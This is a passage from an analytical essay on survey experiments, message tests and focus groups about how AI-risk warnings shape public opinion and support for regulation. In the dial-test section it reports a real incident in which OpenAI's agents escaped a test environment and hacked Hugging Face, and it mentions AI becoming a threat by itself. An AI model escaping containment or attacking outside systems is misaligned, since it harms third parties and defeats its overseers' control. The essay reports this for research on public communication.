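In Study 1, the researchers asked about capability, meaning how likely it was that AI would cause, or be able to cause, a given harm. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, they asked about all three.

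The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
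| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

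Six of the seven rows on present harm are positive, whereas most should be negative if the distraction hypothesis were right about individuals. In Study 1, the existential headlines clearly raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause present harm. People who learn a new reason to fear a technology may become warier of it in general.

The control group read nothing, so some of this rise could come from reading any news about AI. Five stories about powerful machines might make someone think AI is more capable of everything, good or bad. A control group that read neutral news about AI would have better separated this general effect from the effect of these stories' particular content.

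In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi describe this result by saying that present harms remain the greater concern. But most people who are very worried about extinction would also say it is less likely than biased software, which already exists.

Participants rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of present harms or AI's benefits. This is strange, because anyone who takes human extinction literally should presumably rate it far above job losses. Perhaps participants gave all three ratings near the top of the scale, or pictured something milder than extinction.

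### The result that fits the hypothesis

One result in Study 2 does look like distraction. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many other effects the researchers tested for.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in 20 tests will give a false positive when there is no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, 27 of them in Study 2. If none of the 27 were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

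Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.002 among 27 tests becomes 0.054. The fall of 0.42 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.005. If this had been their only test, the researchers would have reported strong evidence of distraction. After correction the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

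The difference between 0.051 and 0.049 is too small to be a good reason to dismiss the result. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss, and missing one here would favour the paper's conclusion, so a critic who fears distraction could reasonably ask for a less strict test.

Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It used the same question with more people per group, and the effect was +0.11. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as 0.42 is very unlikely among Americans like these. A rough average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

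The two results still differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person in that study rated one randomly chosen present harm, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might help explain the gap. Even Study 2 doesn't show a straightforward loss of concern, because the same headlines seemed to make present harms look more likely but less significant.

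There is therefore fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people noticeably less worried about present harms. This evidence does not show whether news about deepfakes and bias makes people less worried about extinction.

### Attention that people have to share

A person can become more worried about two things at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Suppose a Senate committee holds ten hearings on technology each year, and warnings about extinction lead it to devote three of them to existential risk. If the total stays at ten, other subjects lose three hearings, even if every senator is as worried about discrimination as before. If the warnings persuade the committee to hold fifteen in total, the other subjects gain two.

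Surveys taken minutes after people read five headlines cannot show which of these happens. They also cannot show what happens to research grants, reporters' time or the choice of witnesses. The *Nature* editorial and Hanna and Bender's complaint about regulators were mostly about this kind of competition, so the experiments leave much of the critics' case untested.

To test that part, researchers would need to count things such as hearings, news stories, grants and bills before and after a surge in talk of extinction, and compare the counts with what would have happened without the surge. That comparison is difficult because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased attention to every AI risk at about the same time.

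Arvind Narayanan, who doubts forecasts of AI catastrophe, has publicly said he was wrong to worry that such forecasts would distract from AI's present harms. He considered the effect on individual opinion and the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought events had supported neither worry. He gave the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, where he thought the people worried about safety and the people worried about ethics had each benefited from the other's efforts, although they generally would not work together. This is one informed person's reading, but it carries some weight because it goes against his earlier position.

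Talk of present harms may also distract from future dangers. Some people who worry about extinction complain that politicians hostile to "AI ethics" now distrust the word "safety" as well. No experiment described here tests this.

### Warnings about jobs in three countries

Much of what politicians say about AI concerns work rather than extinction. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The experiment ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, ending just before the US presidential election.

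Participants read either no statement or one of three short statements from an invented politician. The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to protect workers and to promote the technology. Readers had to answer questions about their statement correctly before continuing, so they must have taken in at least its main points.

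Of the people given no statement, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The researchers also asked people for arguments for or against intervention and sorted them with a language model. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Uses pro-market arguments | Willing to sign any petition |
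|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | Not given | No clear effect |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made about seven more people in every hundred want intervention. It mostly affected arguments about job losses among people who started out optimistic, while the optimistic statement influenced pessimists. Both tended to bring people's views closer together. Political messages about more familiar subjects often push views further apart, probably because people have already chosen sides.

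The effects were less clear when people chose among nine specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts. People who read the pessimistic statement were keener to tax robots than those who read the optimistic one. But overall, reading anything about the subject seems to have affected support as much as reading a warning. General demand for action may therefore not turn into support for a particular law.

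Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of each worker's occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Making the threat specific may therefore increase support for rules aimed at the technology itself.

The survey then tested behaviour. Participants could say they were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions, matching the three statements, and those who chose one got a link to it at the end. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% of the whole sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

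The people who signed were also a different group from those who had only said they would. Among people who saw no statement, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Of the actual signatures, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one.

The researchers could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so the effects in the table concern only willingness to act. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness, mostly among people with no settled opinion. The pessimistic statement increased demand for action by politicians but had no clear effect on people's willingness to act themselves. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad to describe the effect of a warning like this one.

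Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the US. This estimate assumes everyone would behave like people who had just spent a survey thinking about AI and had a petition one click away. A real campaign would first have to get people's attention.

About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again. They found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any specific policy. If the four groups were of similar size, a comparison between two of them would have had a margin of error of about five points. The second survey would probably have detected an effect of the original size, but could easily have missed one half as large. By then Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, and these events may have overshadowed a short statement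 about robots.

### From one sentence to a full article

The length of a message seems to matter. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) tested whether a single sentence about AI changed Americans' support for developing it. One version promised social progress, and the other, called the "Pandora's box" frame, included the possibility that AI could end humanity. Support was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% after the hopeful one and 55% after the frightening one. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

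In May 2024, another team tested mock news articles of just over 400 words on 3,165 Americans. One article described the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The other covered the same subjects but stressed the risks, such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The control group read only a short definition of AI. All the questions used seven-point scales.

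| Question | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health and other areas (higher is better) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |
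| Trust that science solves problems | No clear effect | −0.22 |

The article on risks had at least twice the effect of the one on benefits, which suggests that bad news about AI is more persuasive than good news. But people may already have known the good news, or the risks article may have been better written. With only one article of each kind, we can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the particular text.

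People's view of AI changed far more than their view of regulation. The average rating of AI's effects fell by 0.80 points, while the average rating of regulation's importance rose by 0.21. This may be partly because many Americans already wanted regulation, so their ratings had little room to rise. Someone can also decide that AI is dangerous without trusting the government to do anything useful about it.

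The fall in trust in science is an awkward side effect, because warnings about AI usually depend on people believing scientists about a danger they can't yet see. A warning that makes people think science mostly creates new problems may slightly weaken the next one. The experiment measured trust in science with only one question, so this evidence is tentative.

The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the control group had no article to skip. The article groups ended up with 829 and 877 people, and the control group with 1,330. Random assignment makes groups alike only if researchers keep everyone they assigned. The article groups may have contained more patient readers, who might already have held different views about AI. The effects are large enough that this probably doesn't explain them all, but it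 could explain some of the smaller ones.

Tone can also affect beliefs and policy support differently. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about catastrophic risk from AI raised people's sense of danger the most, but a hopeful one produced the most support for regulation. The hopeful message also made people more confident that regulation would work, which may explain that support. But the fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. Speakers who want regulation rather than a pause may therefore benefit from spending part of their time explaining how it would help.

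Who delivers a message about AI may matter less than people expect. In an experiment that tested messages about AI's environmental effects, it made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither was selling AI, so we can't infer from this how people would react to an AI company's chief executive.

### Making a distant danger feel close

Warnings about future harm have to make people care about something that has not happened yet, and describing it as near seems to help. In a 2023 experiment, people perceived greater risk when they read that AI's effects would come in the near future than when they read that the effects were more distant. The timing did not change how they saw the benefits. This is some support for including a date in a warning, although a warning with a near date can also be proved wrong sooner.

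*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a more elaborate method from the University of Michigan. Participants wrote a story about their own lives in a future where a policy risk had come true, while an AI system suggested text. They supplied most of the emotion and the first-person point of view, and the AI added concrete details. Other participants read a ready-made story (a vignette) or wrote about something unrelated. The topics were cuts to science funding and protecting satellites from hackers, not AI risk.

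The results are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Topic | Compared with a vignette | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Both | 0.36 to 0.38 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy attitudes | Satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing the story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellite security several times as much as it changed attitudes to science funding. So a speaker can make a danger feel real and still barely change what listeners want done. This may be because people already have opinions about science funding, while hardly anyone has thought about hackers and satellites. If so, AI policy was probably more like satellite security in 2023 than it is now, in that fewer people had opinions about it.

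People who have just written about their own lives falling apart may also feel they should give answers that match what they wrote. The method needs willing participants with time to spare, so a campaign could not easily use it on millions of voters.

### What people want a law to be for

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied framing by varying the purpose of a proposed law. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, so differences in how often they chose proposals with a given feature show how that feature affected their choices.

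Participants compared nine pairs of proposals for AI rules, with three pairs each on workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other features. That gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and people had to choose on other grounds. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, people chose safety roughly 61% of the time. The rest of the time, they preferred innovation or cared more about something else in the proposal.

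The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. It was more modest in India, and China was the only country where it was too small to be statistically clear. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ. People with high incomes, university education and professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. This matters for legislators, who mix mostly with such people.

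Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment does not show whether warnings work, because everyone read the same balanced introduction to AI's benefits and risks. People who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety, but the experiment did not randomly assign those views. Some people may be cautious about everything, which would lead them both to see AI as risky and to care about safety. The proposals also mentioned only "AI harms", so someone choosing safety could have been thinking of surveillance cameras, autonomous weapons or lost jobs.

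Still, the result can help someone decide how to describe a bill. They could present the same testing requirement as a way to protect people or as a way to help the country lead in AI, and in most of these countries the first description starts with an advantage. Researchers who ask people to rank themes address a similar question, but without randomly varying the details of a law.

### Belief, policy support and action

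The experiments used different scales, but dividing each effect by the range of its scale allows a rough comparison. For example, a five-point scale has a range of four points, so a rise of 0.28 points is 7% of the range.

| Experiment and message | Belief about AI | Support for government action | Personal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: five headlines on existential risk | 6% to 7% on the five-point scale | Not among the three main outcomes | Not among the three main outcomes |
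| Battiston and colleagues: pessimistic statement on jobs | 12% more mention job losses | 7% more want intervention | No clear change in willingness to sign |
| Mock news article on risks | 13% | 3.5% | Not measured |

The comparison is crude, because mentioning job losses is not quite the same as believing in them, and a 7% shift means more on a question where almost everyone gives similar answers. Even so, policy support changed less than beliefs in both experiments that measured the two. It is probably easier to tell people something new about AI than to change their view of what governments should do.

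None of these three messages was a forward-looking warning of the kind Amodei gave the Senate. The headlines on existential risk did not also reassure readers about present systems, and the other two texts dealt mainly with jobs and everyday life. The experiments therefore can't show whether saying that AI is fairly safe today would weaken a warning about the future or make the speaker more believable. They also gave people much less material than a book or an hour's talk would, so a full argument could have a larger effect.

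The evidence on action is the thinnest, partly because so few people act that experiments need very large samples to detect a change. If 3% of people sign a petition, an experiment with about 2,700 people in each group can reliably detect only a rise to about 4.3% or more, which is over 40% more signatures. Detecting a rise from 3% to 3.5%, which a campaign would still welcome, would take around 20,000 people in each group.

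## Message tests and focus groups

Few campaigns can afford an experiment on tens of thousands of people, so most rely on message tests and focus groups. Campaigners have published two such studies of AI risk. In the earlier one, warnings about extinction ranked last among six themes. Participants in the later one took future dangers seriously after hearing about present problems and a real incident.

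### Eighteen messages in six themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the Seismic Foundation (a non-profit that campaigns on AI), the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes.

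In the MaxDiff test, each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Someone who saw a message three times, picked it as best twice and never picked it as worst would give it 2 ÷ 3, or +0.67. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. In a hypothetical case where people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, it would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or +0.17.

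If people chose at random, every message would score about zero. Each question adds one best pick and one worst pick, so the positive and negative scores balance, and a score shows only how a message did against the other 17.

| Theme | Result | Who responded most, and other details |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High | The same group, and women; little difference between the three messages |
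| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Mental health | Below zero | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Below zero | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but the youngest adults ranked it above two other themes. The paper's abstract overstates this result by placing existential risk last in every group.

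Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than inequality and mental health, although AI-designed weapons are a future catastrophe and the other two are mostly present harms. Americans therefore did not reject talk of disaster outright. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world security raised the score for weapons. Even so, the result is somewhat encouraging for speakers who, like Amodei in 2023, warn mainly about catastrophes short of extinction.

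With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can greatly lower a theme's score. In one mental health message, the speaker said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two messages averaged zero, so this one accounts for the theme's whole negative score. The three messages on existential risk are an equally small sample of the ways to warn about extinction. Surveying more people would not help much, because with about 3,540 showings, the margin of error on a message's score is already only about 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale above. A better test would have ten or twenty messages on each theme.

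The result also depends on which themes were tested. Jobs may be the best of the six, but a theme that was left out could be better. Misinformation and scams, for example, were not tested. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 Americans talking about AI in their own words, the most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth.

Jobs also has a practical weakness as a theme, because people in focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely linked the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign that chose the top-scoring message could therefore get plenty of agreement but lead people to retrain instead of writing to Congress. Children's safety may be the better choice, because people of both parties care about it and all three messages did similarly well.

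### Why extinction might have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer the psychological explanation that people avoid thinking about their own death, have a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

The first part comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling defensively to their existing beliefs. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention and then makes people push the subject away. However, when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments for Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, they found no clear effect, though some researchers dispute the analysis.

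People also underestimate growth by repeated doubling, even when they are educated and know about this bias. They may therefore dismiss a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development because it feels unrealistic.

The third part draws on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when we connect it to ourselves. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, and a worker can imagine losing a job. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people have only seen one in films.

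The message test ranked themes. It did not measure fear of death, understanding of growth or how personal each message felt, so it can't tell these explanations apart. The ranking does offer some hints, though:

- Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet that theme came third. The public interest in children's suicides is also hard to explain if people shun the subject of death, although a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own.
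- Losing work to AI was mostly a forecast in October 2025, when US unemployment was low. If a poor grasp of growth were the main obstacle, it should have hurt the jobs messages as well.
- Personal connection fits the ranking best, because most people have a job, a child or a grandchild. But non-parents ranked children second, so the connection can't always be direct.

Another, simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which both experts and the public call catastrophe from AI improbable. Someone can face the thought of death calmly and understand exponential growth, yet still not believe the forecast. A speaker would respond to disbelief with evidence, but might need a gentler tone for a listener who is avoiding thoughts of death.

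They acknowledge that their use of the theories is "inferential" and ask for controlled studies. One such study could randomly assign people to hear a warning with or without a mention of death, and with or without a local example. If removing the word "die" made no difference but mentioning the listener's own hospital did, personal connection would seem the better explanation.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. The AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news of individual deaths, and in August 2025, after the Raine family's story, searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This is suggestive, but people search for the details of a shocking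 story for many reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and say it does not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

The film *The Day After*, shown on American television in 1983, depicted nuclear war and helped to mobilise people, which suggests that mass death is not a hopeless subject for campaigners. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers already knew pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, an audience can engage with an enormous danger when it has seen a smaller example. Campaigners on AI did not yet have a good example in October 2025, and on this view they needed an example more than a new subject.

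### Worry about AI and its rank among problems

The team chose everyday themes partly because of an earlier survey. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed roughly 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), says concern about AI was close to becoming mainstream. But when people rated a list of problems, AI came near the bottom, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

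The same people were quite worried when asked about particular effects of AI. About 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. More than half of parents would worry if their child made friends with an AI. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with existing rules by three to one. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives rather than as a separate problem. A campaign can therefore draw attention to AI by linking it to issues people already care about, such as jobs or children.

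The survey also found that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This distrust is a problem for warnings that come from the same developers.

Futurion, a Swedish think tank, repeated many of the questions with 2,013 people in March 2026. In *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"), AI ranks 15th of 19 problems, somewhat higher than in the five countries. 23% of Swedes thought the interests of AI laboratories matched society's, and 38% disagreed. Swedes may be more sceptical than people elsewhere, or opinion may have changed in the nine months between the surveys, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

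Swedes worried most about AI scam calls and sexualised deepfakes of children, at 72% each, compared with 57% for mass unemployment. This is another reason to doubt that a message about jobs would do best against a wider range of messages. Also, only 29% of Swedish workers expected AI to have a large effect on their own job. Yet three in five respondents agreed that people would inevitably lose control of AI models smarter than themselves. Concern about loss of control is therefore common, even if its salience is low.

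AI's rank among public concerns also depends on the list of issues and the date of the survey. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in the US but found it was rising faster than any other. In June 2026, just over a third of people in 15 countries named AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern*. That question was about the future, so one would expect a larger share.

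The Seismic Foundation also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. It gave everyone 15 pairs of opposite statements, asked where they stood between the two, and used a statistical method to sort them into 20 groups with similar answers. It then picked out five groups that were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and more inclined to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of them:

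- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly but are twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost everything in their job.
- "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are older and better off, feel fairly safe at work and worry about society. They sign petitions, and 60% think AI has too little regulation.

These two groups look promising partly because the researchers selected them for concern and willingness to act. The October message test broke down its results by age, sex, parenthood and vote rather than by these groups, so it can't show which messages they prefer. World Guardians already worry about climate change and war, so they might respond better to a warning about catastrophe than the average American did.

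### From a high ranking to a changed mind

A high ranking does not show that a message changes minds, because the people who picked a message about children may already have been worried about children. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure anyone's views before and after, and did not count petitions signed or letters sent. Their claim that the test shows what would mobilise people therefore depends on people correctly predicting their own behaviour. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only about one in fourteen people who said they would sign a petition did so.

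Campaigners have some evidence that ratings are useful. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combines 40 results and finds a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitude afterwards. This is a moderate link, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such correlations can't settle the question because they compare people, while a campaign has to compare messages. In an invented example, two people see message A and two others see message B. Each rates how persuasive the message is, then how much they support a law, both out of 10.

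| | Rating of the message | Support for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Message A, first reader | 4 | 5 |
| Message A, second reader | 6 | 7 |
| Message B, first reader | 6 | 3 |
| Message B, second reader | 8 | 5 |

For each message, the reader who rated it higher also supports the law more. But message B has the higher average rating (7 against 5) and the lower average support (4 against 6). If a large sample, randomly assigned to the messages, produced these averages, a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the message that produces less support for the law.

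Even direct tests of a message's effect can mislead when the differences between messages are small. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a COVID message that appealed to reciprocity seemed to work better than the standard health message in one experiment. A second experiment about two weeks later, in nearly identical conditions, showed no such advantage. The researchers thought the first result might have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic might have hardened between the experiments.

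Blue Rose, which works mainly for Democrats, has run tests that are closer to what a campaign needs. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it used survey experiments to measure how much each of more than 1,000 short videos raised support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support more than videos on other topics. One promised people a guaranteed job, health care and housing, at the expense of the companies that profit from AI.

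This is better evidence than a ranking would be that messages about AI and jobs can change political opinions, but the outcome measured was support for a party, not for safety rules. The promises in the video may also have influenced viewers more than the warning did. The video opens by claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, which is far more extreme than most forecasts. A campaign that repeated this claim would face the problem of false alarms within a few years.

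### Dial tests before and after a real incident

AI agents attacked real companies between the October 2025 message test and the next study. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups by a US firm that tests messages, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The firm recruited conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

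In a dial test, each participant turns a dial from 0 to 100 while listening, so researchers can see which sentences win people over or lose them. They plot each subgroup's responses as a separate line. Engagious' *Why We Use A Secure Government Platform for Market Research* (2020) describes the method and argues that people remember their own reactions badly. Participants can also use the dial to answer questions privately before the discussion, so a confident speaker has less influence on others' first answers.

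The script that worked best had four steps:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.
3. Future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. Specific rules to prevent these dangers, since the companies are not taking safety seriously enough.

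In the first round, step 2 of the script was instead that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain the gap very well, because Musk had worked for the Trump administration in 2025.

Many Americans distrust AI companies' motives for proposing regulations. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about regulations proposed by the industry. About 43% said these were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives were equally strong, and a third were unsure. The question was about proposals, not warnings, but people who think a company's proposals are self-serving may well think the same of its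 warnings.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". It had expected to need present problems as a way into the subject, but not a real case of harm.

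The result fits the response to *The Day After*, whose viewers already had a smaller disaster to think of. It would also make sense if disbelief had been the main obstacle, because an incident gives people evidence but doesn't make death less frightening. The August groups support disbelief and the lack of a familiar example most strongly among the explanations for why extinction tested poorly in October 2025.

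### How much changed between the rounds

The firm published neither its scores nor the number of participants, but its earlier groups of swing voters had 11 people each. If each of the four groups in a round also had 11, the round would include 22 conservatives. If 8 of the 22 found future dangers plausible in July and 14 of 22 did in August, the rise would be 27 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 28 points, so even a change that large could be due to chance.

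The script also changed in several ways at once:

- The incident came in and the three executives went out. Conservatives may have warmed to the script because they no longer had to listen to men they distrusted.
- The new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded with references to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Admitting the resemblance may have made it easier to take the danger seriously.
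- An argument that AI makes people "dumber" had done badly, because users did not think it applied to them. The firm replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

Trippenbach's team had worried that Hollywood stories would make the subject seem unserious. In these groups, the films seem to have helped people picture the danger, though nobody tested the script without the films.

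The order of the steps is the least tested part of the script. Engagious began with the hypothesis that a speaker should start with present problems to earn the credibility to discuss catastrophe. No group heard the steps in another order, so the results can't show whether the order caused the script's success. Perhaps the account of the incident would have worked just as well at the beginning.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to hear one of four versions, each using either the executives or the incident and putting either present problems or future dangers first. With 1,000 people hearing each version, they could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points between any two. They would also need a group that heard nothing about AI, to see whether any version changed minds.

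The firm also played a script for the other side, in which AI brought huge gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of the claims, including that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is encouraging for campaigners, but such sweeping claims are easy to doubt. A critic of regulation could instead talk about compliance costs, small companies or China, which already worried the conservative participants.

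US voters split almost evenly over extravagant praise of AI in a survey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. The survey quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has created and its development a moral obligation. While 32% agreed and 31% disagreed, more than a third did neither.

### Rules that people support for different reasons

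In the first round, participants supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules were:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for emergencies
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

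Some of these rules appeal to people who never think about extinction. Someone may want a say over data centres because of electricity prices, or export controls because of China. Similarly, when Swedes were given a list of measures, about half chose liability for AI companies and 47% chose a kill switch. This matters more to a legislator than the ranking of themes, because people who disagree about the danger can still support the same bill.

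Conservatives liked the specific rules more than "more regulation" in general, because they distrust bureaucracy. Some conservative men also feared that the US would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government was competent to enforce them, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. So a speaker who proposes a specific rule also has to say who would enforce it.

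Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the same overlap between present and future danger. They expect public anger about chatbots and suicide to lead to rules on testing, independent audits, liability and transparency, which could later protect people against catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment".

They concede that this might not happen. Anger about chatbots could lead to age limits and content warnings, which would satisfy the public but do nothing about a dangerous model that has no child users. Whether a rule helps depends on what it requires. A duty to test chatbots for harm to teenagers would produce testers who are experts in psychology, not cyberattacks. A duty to report any serious incident would cover both kinds of harm. Campaigners who leave future danger out of their message still need to make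 sure the bill addresses it.

### One warning in two orders

The difference between the two orders is easier to see in a single warning. This invented version begins with the future:

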